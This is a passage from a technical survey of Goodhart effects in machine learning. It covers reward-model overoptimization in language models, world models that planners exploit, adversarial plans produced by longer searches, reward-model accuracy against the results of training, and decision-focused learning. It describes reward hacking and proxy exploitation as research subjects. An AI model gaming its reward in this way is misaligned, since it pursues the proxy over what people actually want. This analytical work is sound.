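If the errors are normal, the factor for a positive g grows without limit as the threshold rises, so a stricter threshold keeps pushing the true values up. If they are exponential with rate λ, the factor is e^{λg} whatever the threshold, so at some point a stricter threshold stops helping. For example, if the true values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the exponential errors average 0.1, a stricter threshold raises the average true value of the selected actions until only the top 10% are left. That average is then 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 for the top 1% and the top 0.01%.

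If the errors follow a power law, where the chance of an error above x falls only as a power of x, the factor tends to 1. An extremely high prediction then almost always comes from one huge error, so the selected action is no better than one drawn at random.

Errors can also depend on the true value. The monopolist's line, for example, overestimates revenue only at prices where true revenue is zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which worse actions tend to have larger errors. In one version, true values average 1 and can't fall below 0, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Actions with a prediction above 20 then have an average true value of about 1/400, compared with 1 for a random choice.

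The 2025 paper names the outcomes by what happens to the goal in the limit:

| Error | Average true value as selection gets stricter | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards its maximum | Benign |
| Exponential | Stops rising | Weak |
| Power law, independent of the true value | Falls back to the average of all actions | Weak |
| Power law, larger for worse actions | Falls towards its minimum | Strong |

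The 2024 paper used the words differently, calling the effect strong whenever the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the selected actions. This happens even with independent power-law errors and a bounded goal.

A high correlation between predictions and true values gives little indication of which outcome to expect. For heavy-tailed errors, the 2024 paper's rule of thumb is to be no more selective than the top 49% of actions when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, the paper's formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection reaches about one action in 50 billion. The two kinds of error could look identical on a scatter plot of a few hundred points.

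It is therefore hard to know in advance when to stop optimizing. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that it is impossible, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimization. Their argument is sound when no one can measure the true value of selected actions before it matters. Otherwise, developers can watch for the point where true values stop rising, as researchers have done in experiments on language models.

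### Measuring the turn in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing this proxy more strongly. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its "gold" score as the true value and used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

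They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to raise that score. They measured the strength of the optimization by the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. This use of KL divergence has nothing to do with fit, since it compares two policies and leaves the truth out. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

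$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the policy larger barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

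Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal effects. They prove that if the gold scores and the proxy's independent noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, and that bounded noise gives nearly the same result when the bound is small. Noise of this sort can't explain a curve that turns down, but they acknowledge that the noise may have a different distribution. The 1,000 actions above show that a different distribution can produce the fall, since their errors are unbiased and independent of the true values, and the curve still rises to 1.8 and then collapses. A fall in the gold score therefore shows that the search has reached answers the proxy scores inaccurately, but not whether those scores are biased or just very noisy.

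The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

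Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the gain over the initial policy is at most

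$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit holds because a policy within K nats of the initial one can't concentrate enough on the best answers to gain more than σ√(2K), even if every reward is known. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the best achievable result is the highest of about 2pM normal draws, the same quantity that set the size of the optimizer's curse. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

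The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons (M). They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each proxy and recorded the highest gold score. These peak scores grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for the square root of M, and 57% for M. The difference between the first two formulas was clear only for the larger proxies. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

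Collecting more data is a weak remedy because the bound grows so slowly. When the data are the limiting factor, doubling the bound requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Under the theory's rule for how far to optimize, K should grow like log(pM). Best-of-n has a K of about log n, so the number of answers to search should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule gives a growth rate but not a stopping point, because p is a stylized quantity that no one can look up for a real dataset.

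The theory does not explain why scores fall past the peak. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by the expected reward given the comparisons, and extra optimization against such a proxy is at worst useless. The fall must therefore come from proxies worse than this ideal, which include any misspecified one. Both experiments also use a reward model as the ground truth, so neither reflects how the judges' labels differ from what people actually want.

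### Reversed rankings

A reward model scores finished answers. A world model predicts what follows from a sequence of actions, and a planner uses it to work out the value of whole policies. Researchers speak of model exploitation when the planner finds a policy that the model rates highly because the model is wrong about it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a formal definition in terms of rankings. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

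$$V(\pi)>V(\pi')\quad\text{but}\quad\hat V(\pi')>\hat V(\pi),$$

where V is the value of a policy in reality and V̂ its value under the model. The main theorem is that such a reversal exists for almost every imperfect model once the set of policies is rich enough. The exceptions are a model that ranks all policies exactly as reality does and the degenerate cases in which the model or reality gives every policy the same value. "Rich enough" means that the set contains some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities.

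A third route shows how reversals arise. Suppose routes C, S and R succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time, and a model has the right rates for C and R but gives S only 40%. The model still ranks the three routes correctly. But a policy may also choose between routes at random. A policy that takes C with probability 0.7 and R otherwise succeeds 45% of the time, both in reality and under the model. Always taking S is better than this policy in reality, at 50%, but worse under the model, at 40%.

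The proof generalizes this. At any policy, small changes to the action probabilities raise or lower its true value and its modelled value. If the two values do not rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, so they rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the set. Values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behavior of such functions in a small region determines their behavior everywhere, so agreement in one region forces the same ranking of all policies. Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies.

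This result does not apply to a finite list of policies. The model above has no reversal when the only choices are the three pure routes. The paper found that no general guarantee for finite lists holds under the conditions it considered. Its counterexample is harmless, however, because the three policies in it rank in the same order under every possible world model, so using a wrong model could not lead anyone to misrank them.

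The definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, where the dynamics are right and the reward function is wrong. They proved that reversals are unavoidable in that setting on rich policy sets. Their proof does not carry over to wrong world models, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the world model's probabilities. The new theorem covers both settings. Any reversed pair that a wrong world model produces could also come from some wrong reward function in the true environment, but some reversals produced by a wrong reward function could not come from a wrong world model. For example, a function that rewards pressing a left button and one that rewards pressing a right button rank policies in opposite ways. An error about what happens after the press could not cause this reversal, because neither reward depends on what happens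 next.

### What a reversal costs

The existence of a reversed pair does not determine how much regret results. The planner with three routes will still choose C, the best route, so it incurs no regret from misranking S against a mixture it would never use. Reversals between policies of nearly equal true value cause little regret, since choosing the wrong one loses only the small difference. The theorem's proof uses arbitrarily small steps, so it may produce only pairs of this kind. Model A's reversal of the two routes caused substantial regret because it ranked the much worse route first.

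*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety problem, and offers a graded version. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed with a gap of more than ε both in reality and under the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next situation and the truth, over all situations and actions. With a discount factor of γ, a planner looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The paper proves that no ε-exploitation is possible if this horizon is at most

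$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For ε = 1, the limit on the horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps. A model with a δ of 0.01 is safe in this sense for 11 steps, and reaching 101 steps requires a δ of 0.0001. More generally, any horizon below √(ε/δ) is short enough. The limit is consistent with experiments in which longer planning made plans worse.

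The graded definition still does not measure regret, because it also requires a large gap between the policies' values under the model. Suppose two policies are truly worth 10 and 0, but the model values them at 5.0 and 5.1. The planner picks the second policy and loses 10, yet the pair counts as exploitation only for an ε below 0.1. The proof of the safe horizon gives a stronger result than the theorem states. It shows that, within that horizon, the model's value for every policy is within ε of the true value, so the policy the model ranks first has regret of at most 2ε. The model's errors of about 5 in the example could not occur within the safe horizon for a small ε.

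The limit is the best possible for a given δ, but it is often far too cautious for a particular model. The paper compares it with four pairs of world models at a horizon of 10 steps, where values lie between 0 and 10. Two pairs have no reversals, although the theorem allows gaps of up to 7.8 and 5.6. In the other two, the largest reversals have gaps of 0.66 and 4.35, and the model with the smaller gap has the larger δ (0.81 against 0.64). A model's worst-case error is evidently a poor guide to whether a planner using it will choose badly.

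The training data doesn't determine δ either, because δ is a maximum over all situations and actions, including those that never occur in the data. For the monopolist, the predicted and true distributions of demand at a price of 10 hardly overlap, so δ is almost 1 and the safe horizon for any ε is barely more than 1 + ε steps.

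## Testing whether better predictions bring better decisions

The training data may not contain the actions a planner chooses, so testing whether a model is good enough to plan with requires carrying out some of its plans and observing the results.

### Comparing fit with results across many models

The most direct test takes many models, scores each on held-out data, plans with each, and checks whether the better predictors also earn more. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this on two simulated control tasks. In cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in half-cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and recorded the average reward over 10 trials that a planner earned with each. They also measured each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data.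 It correlated with reward as follows:

| Data used to measure fit | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The planner's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole space of situations and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest of these correlations, fit accounted for only about a third of the variation in reward. On cartpole, the correlation shrinks as the data spread beyond the situations the task involves, because a model can then gain or lose likelihood in places the planner never visits. Half-cheetah does not follow this pattern. Its rewards on the expert data fall into two clusters, which Lambert and colleagues link to early trials where the runner failed and could not recover. In a supplement to the paper, *mbrl mismatch*, measuring fit on stretches of whole runs instead of random samples raised the cartpole correlation only slightly.

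The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on samples from the whole space, reward peaked and then declined while the validation loss was still slowly falling. The model with the lowest validation loss was therefore worse for planning than an earlier one.

They also deliberately built a model that fit well but produced bad plans. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models' plans looked alike except around one moment in the run. Finding the worse model took a targeted search, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would end up at one like it. But maximum likelihood would still select it over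 the original, because its likelihood was slightly higher.

Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons on LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarizing camera images. Its planner looks for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the embedding of a goal image. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three versions on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to reach a goal in one of two rooms connected by a door. One version was the developers' release, and the other two were Singh's reimplementations, before and after corrections to their data processing. Each success rate below comes from the same 50 episodes. Prediction errors are scaled so that assuming nothing moves would score 1.

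| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| After corrections | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate versions did better for nearby goals, but the least accurate version did best for distant goals by a wide margin, and extra time increased its lead. The two accurate versions overshot. With 50 steps allowed, they finished an average of 117 and 123 units from the goal, farther than random actions (111), while the least accurate version finished 40 units away.

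The result for nearby goals is less certain than it looks in the table, because the gap between 94% and 84% is a difference of only five episodes (p = 0.06). The reversal for distant goals is too large to be chance, but differences in accuracy may not have caused it. The least accurate version received one past image at a time while the others received three, and Singh trained each reimplementation only once.

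*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA World Models* (Cheung and He, 2026) reduced such confounding by training the released models for five more epochs (passes through the data) and testing them along the way. It used three training seeds and three planning seeds, with 50 test problems each. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by another 11%, but success barely changed. Across the 15 models saved after the first epoch, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On TwoRoom, the extra training cut the error by 93% and changed success by −0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1.

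The TwoRoom result is stronger evidence than the PushT result. If success on PushT had kept rising at the first epoch's rate per unit of error, the later epochs would have added only about one point, too little for these evaluations to detect. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero even if the relationship had continued. On TwoRoom, the planner initially failed about 15% of the time, so success could have risen by a detectable amount, but it did not.

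Cheung and He also found that data coverage mattered. Before the extra training, PushT success was 80% when the block started in a position that was rare in the data and 100% when it started in a common one. The model's predictions were also worse in the rare positions, and a single average over all positions hides the difference between rare and common ones.

Small samples make comparisons of this kind unreliable. When Cheung and He evaluated an unchanged model on a robot-arm task with different planning seeds, success ranged from 58% to 84%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 95% one takes about 430 independent episodes per model. Running both models on the same episodes reduces this number. The measure of fit can also be wrong. Singh found that a normalization layer, which rescales signals inside the network, had inflated one version's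 validation loss about 300-fold.

### When the planner's objective is at fault

A planner can choose badly even when the model's predictions are good. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), Singh traced the overshooting on TwoRoom to the planner's cost function, the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal's embedding. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and the corrected version's predictions were still informative at 75 steps, where their error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But the distance between embeddings stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart, and it fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving farther away.

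Singh replaced this cost with an estimate of how many steps separate two images, learned from recorded runs, and left the model unchanged. The corrected version reached 49 of 50 distant goals, up from 13. The developers' release improved only from 7 to 17, because its predicted embeddings differed more from real ones. With a simpler cost, the distance between positions decoded from the embeddings, the corrected version reached 44 goals and the release reached 35. The more accurate of these two models therefore planned better with both new costs. The 44 is also higher than the 40 that the least accurate version had reached, though that version used the old cost.

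The cleanest way to test whether a model's prediction errors cause poor decisions is to replace the model with the real system. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports this test on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions predicted to come closest to a target. When the simulator made the predictions, the planner succeeded 92% of the time for targets five steps away but 41% of the time for targets twenty steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so perfect predictions would have added only one percentage point. Good actions often don't reduce the distance to a faraway target within five steps, for example when a gripper must first move into position.

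Making the learned predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it ranked actions reliably. Predicting all the way to the target extended that distance and raised success on complete tasks from 30% to 47%. In both studies the predicted value was a poor proxy even when the predictions were good, so neither reweighting the model's errors nor widening data coverage would have solved the problem.

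### Executing the plan after every search iteration

Comparing finished plans doesn't show how the search arrived at them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this for world models used with a planner called the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM first draws 300 random action sequences. It then keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. Normally only the last plan is used, but Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, each time from the same starting situation.

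On Wall, another navigation task with two rooms and a door, they tested a world model called DINO-WM on 148 problems. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the plans' actual cost rose after iteration 11. Both costs use the same formula, one applied to the predicted outcome and the other to the real one, so the growing gap between them comes from the model's predictions. A faulty objective like the one on TwoRoom could not produce this gap.

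Tian and colleagues also measured what share of the predicted cost difference between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. The share fell from 85% at iteration 10 to 44% at iteration 20 of the same search. It is the same kind of quantity as the shrinkage factor in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, so a factor estimated early in the search would have been far too high later.

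They summarize the damage in an adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails among those the plan solved after at least one iteration. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point and failed 64 of them at the end, a rate of 52%. They ran the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. MPPI in the table below is a related planner that averages the candidate plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The last two columns show the success of the final plan alone and with a remedy that the next part explains.

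| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some point | Failed at the end | Adversarial rate | Success alone | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
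| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
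| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six, which Tian and colleagues consider sound, lost at most 8%. The exploitability theorems show that almost every imperfect world model misranks some pair of policies, but a full-length search did little harm in nearly half of these combinations.

The adversarial rate somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares the final plan with the best of 30 attempts. On Wall, no single iteration solved more than about 83 of the 122 problems, so some problems must have switched between success and failure. A planner whose success merely fluctuated would also have a positive rate. Still, the last iteration solved about 25 fewer problems than the best one, which is a large drop.

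The errors on Wall came from a flaw in the training data. The recorded positions moved only half as far per action as the images did. The model learned both, and the planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate was 5% and success was 0.82. The validation loss had looked normal because the validation data came from the same records and contained the same flaw.

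### Recognizing bad plans

Detecting a bad plan before executing it would take fewer resources. Tian and colleagues tried several scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, and measured how well each score separated plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

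The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task with a robot arm. A novelty score, which measures how far the predicted final state lies from the training data, scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These scores fail because the planner selects plans by their predicted outcome, so the bad plans it selects have predicted outcomes that look like ordinary successes. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image.

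Measuring or limiting the actions helped only a little against adversarial plans. On Wall, action size detected these plans with an AUROC of about 0.6, and limiting actions to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the same limit left the rate at 16%, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The remedy in the table, which Tian and colleagues call a round-trip check, looks for contradictions between a plan and its predicted outcome. They trained a small network on real recordings to infer, from two successive states, which actions led from one to the other. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and compares the inferred actions with the planned ones. In these world models, one predicted step covers a block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same next state.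 The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. For a plan a with H blocks, the mismatch is

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

where ẑ_t and ẑ_{t+1} are the predicted states before and after block t, g is the network's estimate of the summed actions, and s(a_t) is the true sum in the plan. The planner then minimizes the predicted cost plus a multiple of r(a). A plan that works only because the model mispredicts its actions tends to have a larger mismatch, so the penalty steers the search away from it.

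On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate to 10%, without changing the world model. Stopping the search at its best iteration would have given a success rate of only 0.56, and a version of the check that tried to infer each action separately reached 0.64. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

However, the check helped mainly when the adversarial rate was high. It raised success in all seven such combinations, significantly in five. In the other six, it brought no significant gain, and success fell in five of them. It added only 0.04 on Reacher, where the actions are forces at the joints and their sum is a weaker guide to the resulting movement. The check also makes less difference when the planner can stop and replan. On Wall, where the standard procedure ends each search after 10 iterations and lets the planner try again, CEM succeeded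 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

### Accuracy and results in reward models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as people do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied why accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a language model will do after training on the reward. Reinforcement learning of the usual kind, known as policy gradient, makes an answer more likely if it scores above the language model's current average. It can learn little when all the answers the model is likely to give have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure these differences with the reward variance,

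$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big],$$

where y and y′ are independent answers from the policy π, here the language model.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them, which affect the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives all likely answers almost the same score. A reward model that gets nearly every ranking wrong can make training faster if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest. The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one language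 model may be a poor one for another.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the score of a strong reward model as the true reward. They compared five ordinary reward models with a sixth, made by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. After one epoch of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. The sixth reward model, though perfectly accurate, raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones.

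These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but slow to learn from. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with results. Slow learning also differs from a Goodhart effect, because it wastes computing time but doesn't push the language model towards bad answers. Accuracy protects against bad answers later in training, when the true reward may level off or fall while the proxy keeps rising. In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised the proxy score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much as others did. The importance of accuracy also depends on how the reward model is used. For best-of-n sampling, which only picks the top-scoring answer, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always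 optimal.

The choice of answers used to measure accuracy also matters. A reward model trained entirely on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs correctly on such answers but only 59% on the language model's own. Training with reward models of this profile worked poorly and tended to end with the true reward falling. A reward model trained only on the language model's own answers scored 63% on other models' answers and 66% on the language model's own. A benchmark built from other models' answers would therefore have ranked it below the first reward model.

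*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which reward errors do harm. During training, the rate at which an answer gains probability depends on how far its reward exceeds the average and on how likely the answer already is. A common but mediocre answer can therefore gain probability and slow progress towards a better one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can speed up learning. Errors about answers that the language model rarely gives do little harm at first, but the guarantee of limited harm weakens exponentially with training time, so it provides little assurance in a long run. The paper also introduces accuracy measures that discount harmless errors. These usually predicted post-training results better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

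*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that had nearly equal accuracy but opposite results when used for training. Both write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, the first scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, and the second scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. Lai and colleagues trained the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily both times, but performance on separate tests collapsed with the first reward model and kept improving with the second. On the first benchmark, a stronger AI model judged the reasons unsound for 59% of the first reward model's correct choices, compared with 40% of the second's. A single pair can't establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse, but it shows that benchmark accuracy could not have predicted it.

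*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that its scores correlated significantly more strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling and a policy gradient method than other benchmarks' scores did. Accuracy may therefore be more useful than the worst cases suggest, if the test questions resemble the ones that matter in use.

### What the tests can reveal before deployment

Comparing many models is practical for anyone who has saved versions from earlier training runs and can plan with them safely. The comparison shows whether a lower held-out loss is a good reason to prefer one version for a particular task and planner. On TwoRoom, the answer changed when the goal moved from 25 to 100 steps away, so developers need to repeat the comparison at the horizon they intend to use. To find out why a plan failed, they also need to run the same planner on the real system's dynamics, which usually requires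 a simulator.

Executing the plan after every iteration can show that a search has become too strong for its model, even when nobody can tell which plans are bad. For 50 problems and 30 iterations, this takes 1,500 executions from reproducible starting situations, and many of the plans will fail. That is reasonable in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot, where one might execute only the plans from a few stages of the search. Tests in a simulator can reveal where the model differs from the simulated world, but not where the simulator differs from the real world.

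A low adversarial rate is also less reassuring than it looks. DINO-WM lost none of the 46 PushT problems it had solved, but a true rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with that result. The rate excludes problems that the planner never solved, so a model that is wrong from the first iteration can have a rate of zero. Results on Wall declined further between 30 and 60 iterations, so a longer search needs a new test.

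Developers can test reward models with less risk, because a language model's answers do no damage until someone acts on them. A short training run can show that a language model improves too slowly with a given reward model. To find out whether the true reward eventually falls, developers have to train past the point where they plan to stop and have a separate judge score the results. If the judge is another reward model, as in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the test will miss any mistakes the two reward models share.

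## Fitting the model by the cost of its decisions

Maximum likelihood ignores the loss, so an obvious remedy is to include the loss when fitting the model. This approach is called decision-focused learning, and operations researchers also call it integrated estimation-optimization or smart predict-then-optimize.

### Predict, optimize, score, update

Suppose a shop's daily demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, and the analyst fits a normal distribution. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 99, so the best order is 461 units, the level that demand stays below on 99% of days. Its expected cost is also 461. The normal distribution closest to the true one in KL divergence has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, so its 99% level is 333. Ordering 333 units has an expected cost of 592, which is 28.5% higher than the best order's, because demand exceeds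 the order on 3.6% of days instead of 1%.

Decision-focused learning corrects the order by repeating four steps:

1. Predict: the model, with its current parameters, gives a distribution of demand.
2. Optimize: the shop computes the best order under that distribution, which is the mean plus 2.326 standard deviations.
3. Score: it works out what that order would have cost on a past day, given the demand it recorded.
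4. Update: it moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this cost.

Adding one unit to the order costs 1 on days when demand is below the order and saves 99 on days when demand is above it. At an order of 333, the average net saving is 2.6. Raising the standard deviation by 1 raises the order by 2.3 units, which lowers the expected cost by about 6. Training therefore keeps raising the standard deviation until demand exceeds the order on exactly 1% of days. If the mean stays at 100, this happens at a standard deviation of 155. The order is then 461 and the regret is zero, but the model's fit is worse by 0.15 nats per observation.

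*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes the same steps for linear problems with features x, such as the weather. A model predicts a cost vector ĉ from x, and the optimizer returns the decision w\*(ĉ) with the lowest predicted cost. The model is scored by how much more this decision costs than the best one under the true costs c. Liu and Liu used the same decision loss to build their distance. In one example, travellers choose between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on x. A straight line fitted by least squares has the higher R² but recommends the wrong road whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits worse but crosses the cost of 1 in the right place, so its decisions are nearly optimal. Only the average cost matters in a linear problem, so a decision-focused fit can improve on least squares here only because a straight line is the wrong model of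 that average.

### When the best action changes in jumps

The shop's order changes smoothly with the parameters, so the update step has a gradient to follow, but the choice of road switches abruptly. Suppose the uncertain road actually costs 1.4 on some day. Any prediction above 1 leads to the fixed road and a loss of zero, and any below 1 leads to the uncertain road and a loss of 0.4. If the model predicts 0.7, a slightly higher prediction doesn't change the choice, so the gradient is zero and training stalls. At a prediction of exactly 1, the loss jumps and has no gradient.

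Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a substitute known as SPO+, which has become a standard choice:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_w\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot w\;+\;2\hat c\cdot w^*(c)\;-\;c\cdot w^*(c).$$

SPO+ is convex in the prediction and never smaller than the decision loss. On the day the road costs 1.4, SPO+ is 1.0 at a prediction of 0.7 and falls steadily as the prediction rises, reaching zero at 1.2. It therefore provides a useful gradient while the decision is wrong, and the gradient becomes zero once the decision is right by a safe margin.

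However, the best model under SPO+ need not be the best under the decision loss. The guarantee that the two agree assumes, among other things, that the true costs are spread symmetrically around their mean. Suppose instead that the uncertain road costs 11 on three trips in ten and nothing on the others, and that the model predicts the same cost for every trip. The average cost is 3.3, so travellers should take the fixed road. Least squares predicts 3.3 and therefore selects the fixed road. The SPO+ loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.5, which selects the uncertain road for every trip, at an average loss of 2.3 per trip.

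Donti and colleagues took another route in 2017, differentiating through the optimizer itself. Let v(a, θ) be the expected loss of action a under the model with parameter θ. At the model's best action a\*(θ), the slope of v in a is zero. Since this must remain true as θ changes,

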